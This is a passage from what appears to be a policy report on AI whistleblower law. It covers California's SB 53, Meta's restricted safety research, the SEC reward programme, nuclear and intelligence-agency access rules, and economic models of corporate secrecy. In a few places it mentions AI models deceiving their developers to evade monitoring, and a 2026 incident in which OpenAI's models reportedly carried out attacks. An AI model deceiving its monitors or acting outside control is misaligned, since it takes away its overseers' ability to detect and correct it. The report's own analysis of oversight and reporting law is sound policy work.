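| Cancelled study of users' ages | Meta was already developing parental controls and a birth-date check | Meta had released the parental controls before it approved the study |
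| Changes after Haugen | They were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions | Managers and lawyers said the aim was to limit risk from leaks |

The researchers never said that Meta had stopped all safety research, so the figure of 180 studies does not rebut their main charge. Sattizahn's own 2023 survey found that nearly half of VR users had experienced harm. Meta has a better argument about the German interview. European law defines personal data broadly, and a recording in which relatives discuss a child might qualify even if nobody interviewed the child. A cautious lawyer could have ordered the deletion on those grounds, although Sattizahn says the reason he heard was that the data was "too risky".

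The lawyer's message about users under 13 shows that lawyers influenced what researchers asked, but it doesn't show whether the researchers could refuse. Meta said the lawyer was helping a researcher stick to the approved purpose of a study. Sattizahn says his manager told him he might well be right to object but had to follow the legal department anyway. If so, the lawyers' advice was in practice a veto.

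Sattizahn might have had a grievance, since Meta fired him about six months after he told its leaders that it was violating a children's privacy law. That is less reason to doubt the whole group, because two of the six still worked at Meta when they made the disclosure. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. Sattizahn was a witness in that case. The verdict makes the researchers' general account more credible, but the jury did not decide whether lawyers had edited their reports.

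Both sides accept that Meta changed its research process after Haugen's disclosures. The effect of the change is harder to judge because Savage and Sattizahn both moved to VR only months later, in early 2022, and some of the extra scrutiny they faced may have been due to the new subject. But Sattizahn had already worked on user safety at Facebook Marketplace, and he says the first restrictions began in the autumn of 2021, before he moved.

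### Less research, but new whistleblowers

The case is some of the best evidence that a disclosure can make later warnings harder to give. Haugen could show outsiders what Meta had found about teenagers on Instagram. Savage told the Senate that she could not say what percentage of children suffered harm in VR because Meta had not let her do the research. She could describe what she had seen and read, but without that research a regulator would have found it much harder to judge the size of the problem.

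Yet the restrictions did not stop six researchers from coming forward with documents. Two of them, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, joined Meta in the spring and summer of 2022, after it had become less open than when Haugen worked there, but they still learned enough to warn Congress. The researchers could also report the restrictions themselves. If a lawyer tells an employee not to ask about children, the employee can report that instruction without knowing what the answer would have been.

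Warnings of this kind can start an investigation, but they may come late. The disclosure reached Congress about three and a half years after the restrictions began. Congress did hear from at least one Meta insider in between, as Senator Blumenthal noted that another whistleblower, Arturo Béjar, had testified in 2023 about teenagers' experiences on Instagram. No one can know how many employees would have spoken if they had been free to study the harm and discuss it with colleagues.

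Fear of further secrecy may also deter potential whistleblowers. Savage deliberated for a long time before coming forward, and told the senators she worried that her testimony would endanger her former colleagues and their field of research at Meta. An employee who expects colleagues to lose their access after a warning has a reason to stay silent, even if the employee is protected from dismissal.

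DeFriez and Sevedge both lost their jobs in 2026. In a July letter to Meta's leaders, Grassley (2026) relayed their lawyers' allegation that Meta dismissed them for cooperating with Congress and used a reorganisation as an excuse. The lawyers say that managers had consistently rated both men highly and that each was the only member of his team to go. They also say Meta could identify the two anonymous researchers from details in their declarations, document titles and its records of who had opened which files. Journalists had also shown the company an original message sent to DeFriez when they asked it for comment. If the lawyers are right, reporting anonymously to Congress gave the two men little protection once outsiders began asking about their evidence.

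AI companies may not behave as Meta did. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony PlayStation and knew people at Google, said he had not heard of such deference to lawyers anywhere else. There is no comparable public evidence of lawyers forbidding safety research at OpenAI.

### Why the case cannot isolate a legal right

Haugen used both a legal channel and the press, so Facebook faced possible investigations and damaging headlines at the same time. Its stated reasons in October 2021 mostly concerned publicity, such as the risk that people would misunderstand complex work. Savage testified that Meta referred to the episode as a "leak". A purely confidential report to the SEC might have provoked a much milder reaction, or none if the company never learned of it.

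Employees gained no new warning right in 2021 either. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report securities fraud, had covered Facebook's staff since the company listed its shares in 2012. Facebook kept much of its open culture for the next nine years, while staff had a right to report at least some kinds of misconduct. This is only mild evidence against the idea that a right alone makes a company secretive, because the right was narrow and Facebook may not have expected anyone to use it as Haugen did.

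Other laws also gave Meta reasons to avoid knowing certain things. Savage says that if Meta could identify users under 13 more reliably, it would have to close so many accounts that its usage figures would fall. Sattizahn says lawyers told him dozens of times that an outside audit might reveal that the company knew about harms. Meta could have had both motives even if no employee had ever taken concerns outside the company. Ordinary leaks also continued. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg complained in January 2025 that everything he said leaked, and that an executive's memo threatening to fire leakers then leaked too.

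The 2025 disclosure makes it easier to separate the effects of a protected report from those of publicity, because the researchers went to Congress almost four months before the story appeared in the press. All of Meta's known reactions came after the story. In September, human resources staff deleted DeFriez's internal post sharing the article. In November, Meta tried to make Sattizahn identify the anonymous researchers, and a court upheld his objection. The two dismissals followed in January and May 2026. But Meta may not have known about the disclosure until journalists contacted it. If so, Congress had kept the disclosure secret, and the lack of a known reaction over the summer is not evidence that Meta would have tolerated a confidential report.

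## What happened in finance, nuclear power and government

The effect of a legal right alone is easier to study in finance than at Meta. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to reward people who report breaches of securities law. The SEC's programme opened in August 2011 and covered almost every listed company in the United States at once, and no mass leak of company files had prompted it. Nuclear operators have had to tolerate whistleblowers for even longer, while also following strict security rules. The US government, by contrast, sharply cut access to its files after two enormous leaks.

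### Rewards for reporting to the SEC

Anyone, employee or not, can send the SEC a tip about a possible breach. If the tip leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 financial year, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The year before, it awarded over $255 million, including about $98 million split between two people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). SB 53 and the federal AI whistleblower bill offer no such rewards, so finance shows how companies behave when employees have a much stronger incentive to report than AI staff do.

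The programme is also less overloaded than its totals suggest, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 of the 27,000 in 2025.

Companies that lobbied against the programme argued that it would undermine their internal reporting systems. The best figures on this are from the SEC (2022), which reported that about 60% of award recipients in the 2021 financial year were current or former insiders. More than 75% of those insiders had raised the problem internally first, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it.

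These figures cover only people whose tips succeeded, and the SEC can increase an award for someone who reports internally, so internal reporting may be less common among employees in general. It is also hard to tell whether the share has changed since 2021 because, according to *Going Darker*, a critique of the programme's transparency, the SEC left it out of its next annual report.

Employees who report only to their managers also take a legal risk. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who wants that protection therefore has a reason to go to the SEC early, even if a manager might have fixed the problem.

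### Effects on company accounts

Two groups of researchers have tested whether the programme reduced misreporting. This is hard to test mainly because the programme reached all listed companies at about the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

Berger and Lee found a comparison group through state law. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state and were broad enough to cover financial fraud. If such a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, the company's false accounts could count as fraud against the state. Whistleblowers at those companies could therefore already be paid before Dodd-Frank, so the new programme should have changed the companies' behaviour less.

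Berger and Lee compared them with companies that had faced no such law. They used the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% more at the newly exposed companies, depending on the statistical model. The earlier state laws had reduced it by 11.5%, with a larger effect where they offered whistleblowers more money. Berger and Lee did not assess the laws' drawbacks for companies, which would include any loss of internal communication.

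Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found a significant fall in the likelihood of fraud. Their earlier results, reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), concern accruals, which are income and expenses that a company records before any cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to make the accounts look better, for instance by recording a sale too early. Between 2006 and 2014, accruals that a company's cash flows and other figures could not explain fell by about 11% after the programme began.

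Wiedman and Zhu made two comparisons to rule out other causes. US health care companies, which already faced paid whistleblowers under an older federal law, showed no significant fall, and the fall was larger at US companies than at Canadian ones. Among 224 companies with rated internal reporting programmes, those with the worst programmes improved their accounts most. The 2023 article attributes the overall reduction in fraud to better internal whistleblower programmes and more capable members of audit committees, the board groups that oversee a company's accounts.

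Both measures come from published accounts. If companies had kept misreporting and only hidden it from more of their staff, the false figures would still have been in the accounts, and the measures should not have fallen. So at least some companies seem to have stopped misreporting, though they may still have told fewer employees about other things.

Berger and Lee also suggest why a right to report might make managers want more information to circulate. Even honest managers do not know about every fraud their employees have noticed, so they have to look for problems before a whistleblower reports them to the SEC. They can do that only if bad news reaches them. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose engineers notice a fault before its leaders do, but this would give those leaders little reason to share a bad test result with other teams.

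A study summarised by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) found that company insiders more exposed to the new programme made fewer share purchases that appeared to rely on private information. The study interpreted this as a sign that they feared being caught.

Investors apparently expected the programme to do more good than harm. In *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015) found that US shares rose significantly compared with Canadian and global ones around the events leading up to the programme. They also found that the companies that lobbied against the rules, supposedly to protect their internal systems, had significantly weaker systems than companies that didn't lobby. A lobbying company's prediction that a right to report will damage internal communication is therefore poor evidence unless the company also shows that its own channels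 work.

### What employees reported internally

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal reporting systems. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

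This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage internal reports and avoid lawsuits. But it suggests that a company with many internal reports isn't necessarily in worse shape than one with few. In their 2018 summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

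Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, and that share fell after Dodd-Frank. Employees may have taken accounting problems to the SEC instead, companies may have had fewer such problems, or fewer employees may have been able to see the accounts. The share would also fall if complaints about other subjects, such as harassment, became more common.

None of these studies of accounts, trading and internal reports measured how many employees could see sensitive information before and after the programme began. Stubben and Welch came closest, because their records show how people learned of the alleged misconduct, but only for those who reported it. To test the worry directly, researchers would also need to know how many others could have learned of the same misconduct, and whether that number fell.

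### Models in which rewards lead to secrecy

Economists Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng have shown that such a fall is at least possible. In their model, a manager who discovers a defect must decide whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it to a regulator. With moderate rewards for reporting, the manager shares the information and the worker usually fixes the defect. With very large rewards, the worker is so likely to report that the manager says nothing. The number of whistleblowers then falls and the defect remains, according to McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. Zheng compares this with Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder tightly controlled information about its faulty devices.

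Nan and Zheng's result differs from the earlier calculation, in which a strong enough right made a company open again, because their manager has only one worker to tell. The company in the earlier calculation became open again only because many employees could warn outsiders, which left it little hope of keeping the danger secret. Nan and Zheng's result therefore fits best where only a manager knows about a danger, which is unlikely when a whole team has run the test that revealed it.

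Managers can also mislead their staff instead of keeping quiet. In Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, a manager tells an employee how well a project is going, and the employee can leak the message to investors. The firm's final value is

ω − β(a − ω)²

where ω is the project's true cash flow and a is the employee's action, which works best when it matches ω. The number β shows how much a mismatch costs.

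Stronger rewards for whistleblowing make investors pay more attention to the leak. This discourages the manager from diverting the firm's money, but it also encourages him to exaggerate to the employee. The employee does not know by how much, and so acts on worse information. If β is large, very strong rewards can make the firm worse off overall. Banerjee and colleagues find that better mandatory public disclosure avoids this problem, because investors then depend less on the leak.

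An AI company whose engineers build on one another's safeguards probably has a high β. A false reassurance could harm those engineers more than silence would, since silence might at least prompt them to ask questions.

A company might also choose to learn less. *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* (Nan) models a manager who sets up a system that gives early warnings of defects. If nobody can blow the whistle, a perfectly accurate system is best for the firm. If an employee can, the manager may prefer a less accurate one, partly because a false alarm can lead to a needless report. With large rewards for whistleblowers, the best system leans towards optimism when a defect is thought likely and towards pessimism when it is thought unlikely. By this logic, an AI company with serious reasons to expect a dangerous result would choose a test that tends to miss it.

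Employers could also respond by turning down workers who might report them. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, consider an employer who intends to break the law whether or not it hires a particular worker. It will hire the worker only if the profit they bring is at least the punishment multiplied by the chance that they will report, given the reward for reporting. If there is a 5% chance of a report and the punishment is $100 million, a worker who would add less than $5 million in profit is not worth hiring. De Mot and Mungan have no direct evidence that employers do this, and note that employers have good reason to hide it.

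The fear that rewarding whistleblowers will make companies restrict information is more than 15 years older than the SEC programme. De Mot and Mungan trace it to Howse and Daniels, who suggested in 1995 that senior managers might reorganise a company to keep evidence of wrongdoing from potential whistleblowers. These models and arguments explain why a company might do this, but not how often companies do.

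### Contracts that discouraged reports

The best-documented way companies resisted the SEC programme was by writing contracts and policies that stopped people from using it. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits "any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report.

By the end of the 2021 financial year, the SEC had brought 14 cases under the rule. In one, it found that Guggenheim Securities' compliance manual and training materials forbade employees to contact any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. In another, it alleged that GPB Capital had used confidentiality and separation agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC, and had retaliated against an employee who did. A court also let the SEC apply the rule outside employment, against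 a company that had allegedly settled with investors on condition that they did not talk to the regulator.

The SEC brought 11 more cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers in 2024, the most in any year, including one with a record $18 million fine, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*. The increase may reflect more effort by the SEC as well as more misconduct by companies.

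For a company, the advantage of a gag over compartmentalization is that it makes each informed employee less likely to warn outsiders while letting everyone keep using the information at work. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements had a similar appeal. When a regulator starts to punish gags, restricting access becomes relatively more attractive, so the SEC's enforcement could in principle have pushed some companies towards compartmentalization. Such a shift would be hard to see in the enforcement record, because the SEC can object to the text of a contract, but leaving an employee out of a meeting creates no such text.

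### Nuclear power

US nuclear plants combine a strong right to report with much stricter security than most companies have. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars employers from punishing workers who report suspected safety violations internally or to the government. Congress passed the first version of this protection in 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a matching rule, 10 CFR 50.7, and can fine a company or suspend its licence for breaking it. The rule also bans employment agreements and settlements that discourage workers from going to the NRC.

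At the same time, the NRC requires plants to restrict access. Under 10 CFR 73.56, anyone entering the protected parts of a reactor site without an escort must first pass background checks and a psychological assessment, and colleagues must report worrying behaviour afterwards. Other rules limit details of a plant's physical defences, known as Safeguards Information, to vetted people with a need to know.

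These restrictions are meant to prevent sabotage and theft, and the NRC tightened them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They mostly concern guards, alarms and barriers. An engineer who checks a cooling pump needs its design and maintenance records, but doesn't need to know where the guards stand. Security rules can therefore be strict without withholding the information employees need to give a safety warning. An AI company could similarly lock up model weights while letting staff read about failed safeguards, although some test results are dangerous to spread.

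In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found that the company's Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut was moving all of its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, which he believed broke the terms of its licence. He had access to safety records, but he still spent years pressing his managers before taking the matter to the NRC in 1995. The next year the NRC ordered the company to accept independent oversight of how it treated employees who raised concerns. His case shows why a regulator might think such oversight necessary even where retaliation is illegal.

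Vetting could also become a form of retaliation, since a worker who loses unescorted access often cannot do the job. The NRC's rules give people who are refused access a right to a review, but that right is less help to someone whose managers stop sending them reports. The nuclear rules show that a right to warn and strict security can coexist, but they do not show whether managers quietly exclude people who complain.

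### The US government after Manning and Snowden

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Manning could copy the cables because the State Department had shared them through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret material. Agencies had been sharing more information since the attacks of September 11, 2001, which investigators blamed partly on agencies' failure to share what they knew.

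Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, told a Senate committee in March 2011 that the department had quickly cut its database of cables off from SIPRNet. The Defense Department disabled copying to removable media on most SIPRNet computers. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that runs or uses classified networks to set up a programme to detect insider threats. Minimum standards followed in November 2012 and required agencies to monitor what employees do on those networks.

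These measures did not stop Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped administer the NSA's computer systems. His disclosures began in June 2013. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, soon announced a rule requiring two people to be present for certain sensitive tasks. In August he said the NSA planned to replace about 90% of its system administrators with automation. But the Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

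Some of these restrictions hindered mass copying much more than ordinary warnings. An analyst who can read a report but cannot save it to a disc can still describe it to an inspector general. Cutting other agencies off from the cables did mean fewer people could read them, and replacing administrators with software also reduces the number of people who might come across something wrong. An AI company that fears bulk theft could start with limits on copying, which interfere less with warnings.

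Access records also made leakers easier to find. In 2017 someone sent a news organisation a classified NSA report on Russian attempts to interfere in the US election. According to an FBI affidavit, an audit showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the news organisation from her work computer. An employee thinking of showing a document to a regulator may fear the same kind of audit.

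The government had official channels for warnings throughout this period. A 1998 law let intelligence staff take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general, although it did not itself forbid retaliation. Over the next 12 years, agencies came to share more files. They began sharing less after Manning's leak, much as Meta restricted its internal groups after Frances Haugen's disclosures.

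In his order, Obama even said that the new insider-threat programmes should not try to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. A year later, Presidential Policy Directive 19 forbade officials to retaliate against intelligence employees who used approved channels, including by revoking their security clearances. The government was both restricting access and strengthening protection for whistleblowers. Mass leaks explain the restrictions much better than the earlier, weak warning right does, and the government would probably have imposed them even without that right.

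### How far this applies to AI companies

These cases make it less likely that a confidential right to warn would by itself lead AI companies to broadly restrict access to information. Employees of listed companies could earn millions of dollars by reporting their employers, and many of those companies seem to have improved their accounting and internal reporting channels. The clearest cuts in access came after people took huge numbers of classified files and gave them to the press.

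But a listed company can protect itself from the SEC by obeying the law, and can then let every accountant see the books without fear that a tip will lead to a penalty. Obeying the law would not give AI companies the same protection if employees had a right to report dangers that break no law. The companies may not even know how to remove the danger, since nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving the people who monitor it. Correcting false accounts can be painful and expensive, but it does not require new science. The best explanation for the results in finance is that companies fixed the problem, and this may be much harder for AI companies.

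AI companies' secrets also make them more like the NSA than like an ordinary listed company. A foreign government would gain a great deal from a frontier model's weights, but little from learning that a retailer had recorded its sales too early. A manager at an AI company who wants to hide a bad result can therefore plausibly claim to be restricting access to it for security. Managers at these companies mostly decide for themselves which information counts as a security secret, whereas in nuclear power a regulator decides.

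The most important difference is probably the number of people who know about a problem. Most of the organisations in Beri and Baker's 30 cases, where repeat whistleblowing was common, were very large, whereas only a few dozen people at an AI company may understand a particular test. If the company responded to a warning right by telling fewer people, it could silence a larger share of the possible whistleblowers than a bank could. Finance also depends less on insiders to expose wrongdoing, since about 40% of the SEC's award recipients in 2021 came from outside the company. Investors and analysts can find fraud by studying published accounts, but outsiders cannot test a model that a company has never released.

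## Whether the wording of the law rewards restricting information

A company that fears warnings has to consider how the law defines which employees are protected, what they may report and who may receive the report. California's SB 53 gives such a company some reasons to hide information from staff, but also a reason to share it. It also lets the company reduce its exposure by changing job descriptions without changing anyone's access to information.

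### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 protects warnings about dangers that break no law only when they come from covered employees, whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. The size of this group depends partly on what counts as an incident. In the whistleblower provisions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the term includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to loss of property. Anyone who works on information security helps to prevent that, so LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. The definition used for company reporting is narrower and includes such access only if someone dies or is injured. A theft of weights might therefore create no duty to report, even though the engineers who guard against it are covered employees.

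On a narrow reading, the law covers only safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects disputes over such terms because companies tend to interpret them in ways that narrow a law's scope. According to LawAI, the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A clause requiring courts to construe the law liberally also favours this broader reading.

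Early drafts of the bill would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators narrowed this group in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies had pressed the bill's author to consider the harm from insiders who might reveal proprietary information. If too many people had the protections, Gandhi said, the number who might use them unfairly "goes really high". His account is good evidence that AI companies see the number of protected employees as a source of risk. It also shows that, besides restricting information, they could reduce that risk by lobbying for a smaller protected group.

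The narrow definition probably weakens the incentive to restrict information. In the earlier example, a warning right that made all 500 informed people twice as likely to warn a regulator raised the chance of at least one warning from 39% to 63%. If only 50 of the 500 are covered employees, the chance rises to just 42%. The company has no new reason to hide the danger from the other 450, because the right doesn't make them more likely to speak. It also can't easily hide the danger from the 50, who need the test results to do their jobs. A need-to-know rule would therefore leave the covered employees informed, but there are too few of them for the right to make a warning much more likely.

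A company could make the group smaller still by reassigning duties. Suppose 50 people test models and recommend safeguards. The company could make ten senior staff responsible for assessing risk and describe the other 40 as engineers who run tests and pass on the numbers. All 50 would see the same results, but the 40 would have to persuade a court that they were responsible for risk despite their job descriptions. SB 53 does not specify whether this depends on formal duties or actual work. A sympathetic court might look at the work, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before knowing how a court would rule.

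The company can't shrink the group of covered employees to zero, because a large developer must publish and follow a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and somebody has to hold those duties. It must also tell covered employees about their rights. If it does this through a yearly written notice, each of them must acknowledge it, which creates a list that a court could later compare with people's actual work. But the company can post a notice in the workplace instead, and then it doesn't have to draw up a full list.

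Raising concerns about risk may be part of a covered employee's job. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide AIWI published in July, that employers could argue that such employees were merely doing their work and so were not whistleblowers. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, has a clause that rules out this argument for reports of violations, but SB 53's section on covered employees does not.

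### What everyone else may report

Every employee may still report a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If the summary is false, an engineer who has seen the results can report it to the attorney general, but one who has not seen them has nothing to compare the summary with and would probably lack the reasonable cause that the statute requires. In this case the law does reward a company for restricting test results, because everyone who can read them has a protected right to report a false summary.

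SB 53's exemption for honest mistakes could add to this incentive. A false statement about catastrophic risk is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose testers find that a safeguard fails one time in five, but nobody tells the employee who writes the company's public report, and she writes that the safeguard works. If a court considered only what she knew, the company would benefit from keeping bad results from the people who write its public statements. But a court could instead decide that publishing the claim without asking the testers was unreasonable, which would remove that benefit.

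The same protection gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Employees can report a clear breach if a company breaks a promise to pause a release when a safeguard fails more than 1% of the time, but not if the company promised only to take appropriate measures. LawAI criticised a similar incentive in the draft California policy report. SB 53 removes the incentive only for covered employees, who can report some dangers regardless of what the framework promises.

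Contractors have neither protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their removal from the bill among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Outside evaluators are also unprotected, even if they take part in a government investigation. A company could therefore hand its most sensitive tests to an outside firm and let few of its own employees see the results. If a tester at that firm told the state about a danger, the company could end the contract. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees. Outsourcing would help a company less in New York, where the general statute protects individual contractors.

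### Why a company may gain by informing staff

LawAI also found an incentive to share information with employees. A frontier developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Employees who don't know that the company has told an authority may report the incident themselves.

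Suppose a company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that it has lost control of a model, which has interfered with equipment at a chemical plant and injured two workers. More people could be hurt. Fifteen engineers help stop the model. At 8 p.m. the company's lawyers inform the authorities, but nobody tells the engineers.

By 9 a.m. on Tuesday the deadline has passed. An engineer who has heard nothing may reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, and may call the attorney general. California law would protect her even though she is mistaken, because it requires only a reasonable belief. It would probably protect her even though the state already knew about the incident. In a 2023 case about a bar worker's unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court ruled that section 1102.5 can protect a report even when the recipient already knows of the violation.

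The company would then have to answer the attorney general's questions during an emergency and explain any differences between the two accounts. If each of the 15 engineers has a 10% chance of calling, the chance of at least one call is 79%. Suppose the company emails them on Monday night to say when it made the disclosure and which agency received it, and this lowers each engineer's chance of calling to 1%. The chance of at least one call then falls to 14%. The email takes almost no effort to send and reveals little that the engineers did not already know.

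This incentive gives the company a reason to tell the 15 people who already know about the incident that it has reported it, but no reason to tell anyone else about the incident. The email also doesn't have to include the disclosure itself, so the engineers might not be able to tell whether the lawyers had played down the danger. A company that has decided to break the law by not reporting has a strong reason to keep its staff uncertain.

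Few incidents trigger the 24-hour deadline. LawAI concludes that harm must usually have occurred already. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. The law therefore set no deadline that staff could suspect OpenAI of missing. The law's scope may change. In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had asked the state to expand the law's safeguards.

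### Regulators and the public

Achiam objected to broad disclosure mainly because employees could choose to give confidential information to outsiders. SB 53 limits that risk by protecting external reports only when they go to the attorney general or a federal authority. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government.

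The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 took its final form, explains why such limits matter. If a law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Having a designated government office receive warnings would reduce both risks, especially if the law protected no other route. Each warning would then do the company less harm, which weakens its reason to restrict information among its employees.

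Employees may still hesitate to give regulators technical details. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not clearly protect a covered employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 forbids the employer to retaliate but grants no immunity of its own.

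A regulator also has to be able to act on a warning. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. A company that expects a report to have no consequences has little reason to hide the danger from staff. If California gave its officials more power, warnings would become more useful, but companies would also have more to gain from preventing them.

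The EU's directive adds a limited right to go public. Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure when there is grave or urgent danger, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed, but they don't recommend this protection for US law because they consider it unprecedented there. They don't argue that it would make companies more secretive.

In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on overnight flights. "Unprecedented" is therefore too strong a word for legal protection of such disclosures by government employees. But MacLean relied on a law for federal staff, which would not help an engineer at a private AI company.

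The effect of a right to go public depends on its conditions. If employees could take any test report straight to a newspaper, a company would have a strong reason to keep such reports from most of them. If they could go public only after officials had failed to respond properly, the company could lower its risk by fixing the problem and answering officials quickly. It would still risk public disclosure if the officials were slow. EU authorities normally have three months to give feedback to the person who made the report, which is long enough for a company to release a model.

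### Losing access after a warning

The closest known case involving loss of access comes from finance. In July 2019 an employee of NS8, a fraud-detection company, sent a tip to the SEC, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Highlighting Whistleblower-Related Rules* (2022). The next month he complained to David Hansen, the chief information officer, that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers. He said he would tell customers and investors if the company did nothing.

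Hansen told the chief executive, and the two men removed the employee's access to company systems, including customer data, according to the SEC (2022). The chief executive took away the employee's administrator privileges on one system but left him able to read it, "so it looks like an error" (Cooley PubCo, 2022). The chief executive fired him later that week.

The SEC charged Hansen with impeding a whistleblower, under the same rule it uses against gag agreements. Armstrong Teasdale's *Recent SEC Settlement Extends Whistleblower Protection Rule Into Data Security* reports that he settled and paid $97,523, and that the SEC did not use its separate rule against retaliation. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that Hansen's actions had at most affected what the employee could tell the SEC and had not stopped him from contacting it (Peirce, 2022). Because Hansen settled, no court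 had to choose between these views.

Against an AI company in California, retaliation is the more promising claim. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) describes SB 53 as barring "adverse action" against covered employees, but the law does not define "adverse action." In a 2005 discrimination case against L'Oréal, the California Supreme Court held that the term covers treatment reasonably likely to impair an employee's performance or prospects, but not minor slights. A state appeals court applied that test to section 1102.5 later that year. Under this test, a safety researcher who could no longer read test results would have a good argument because she could not do her job, while an engineer who used to read them out of interest would have a weaker one.

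The employee must first show that her warning probably contributed to her loss of access. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed her access anyway for legitimate reasons. This would be hard to prove if it removed only her access three days after she called the attorney general, and much easier if it had planned the change for months and removed access for 200 other people on the same day.

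Employers usually have another explanation for firing an employee who raised concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Retaliation may be even harder to prove when an employee quietly loses access to information, because the company need not give any reason.

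The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A temporary court order could matter more. Under SB 53, a covered employee can request one by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing it would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An order restoring access could come before the company releases the model, whereas a lawsuit for damages might take years.

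### Rules that apply to everyone

A general access rule is much harder to challenge. SB 53 forbids any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing" the information it protects. An employee could argue that a rule against reading a test report also prevents her from disclosing it. But the ban applies to information that she reasonably believes reveals a danger or a violation, and she would have difficulty forming that belief about a report she has never seen. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to its files on the risks of companies' internal models to staff who need to know, so legislators probably did not intend to forbid companies from having a similar rule.

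The table gives the likely legal position of several measures in California. Courts have yet to settle many of these questions under SB 53.

| What the company does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Requires staff to get approval before contacting the attorney general | Unlawful if it prevents protected reports |
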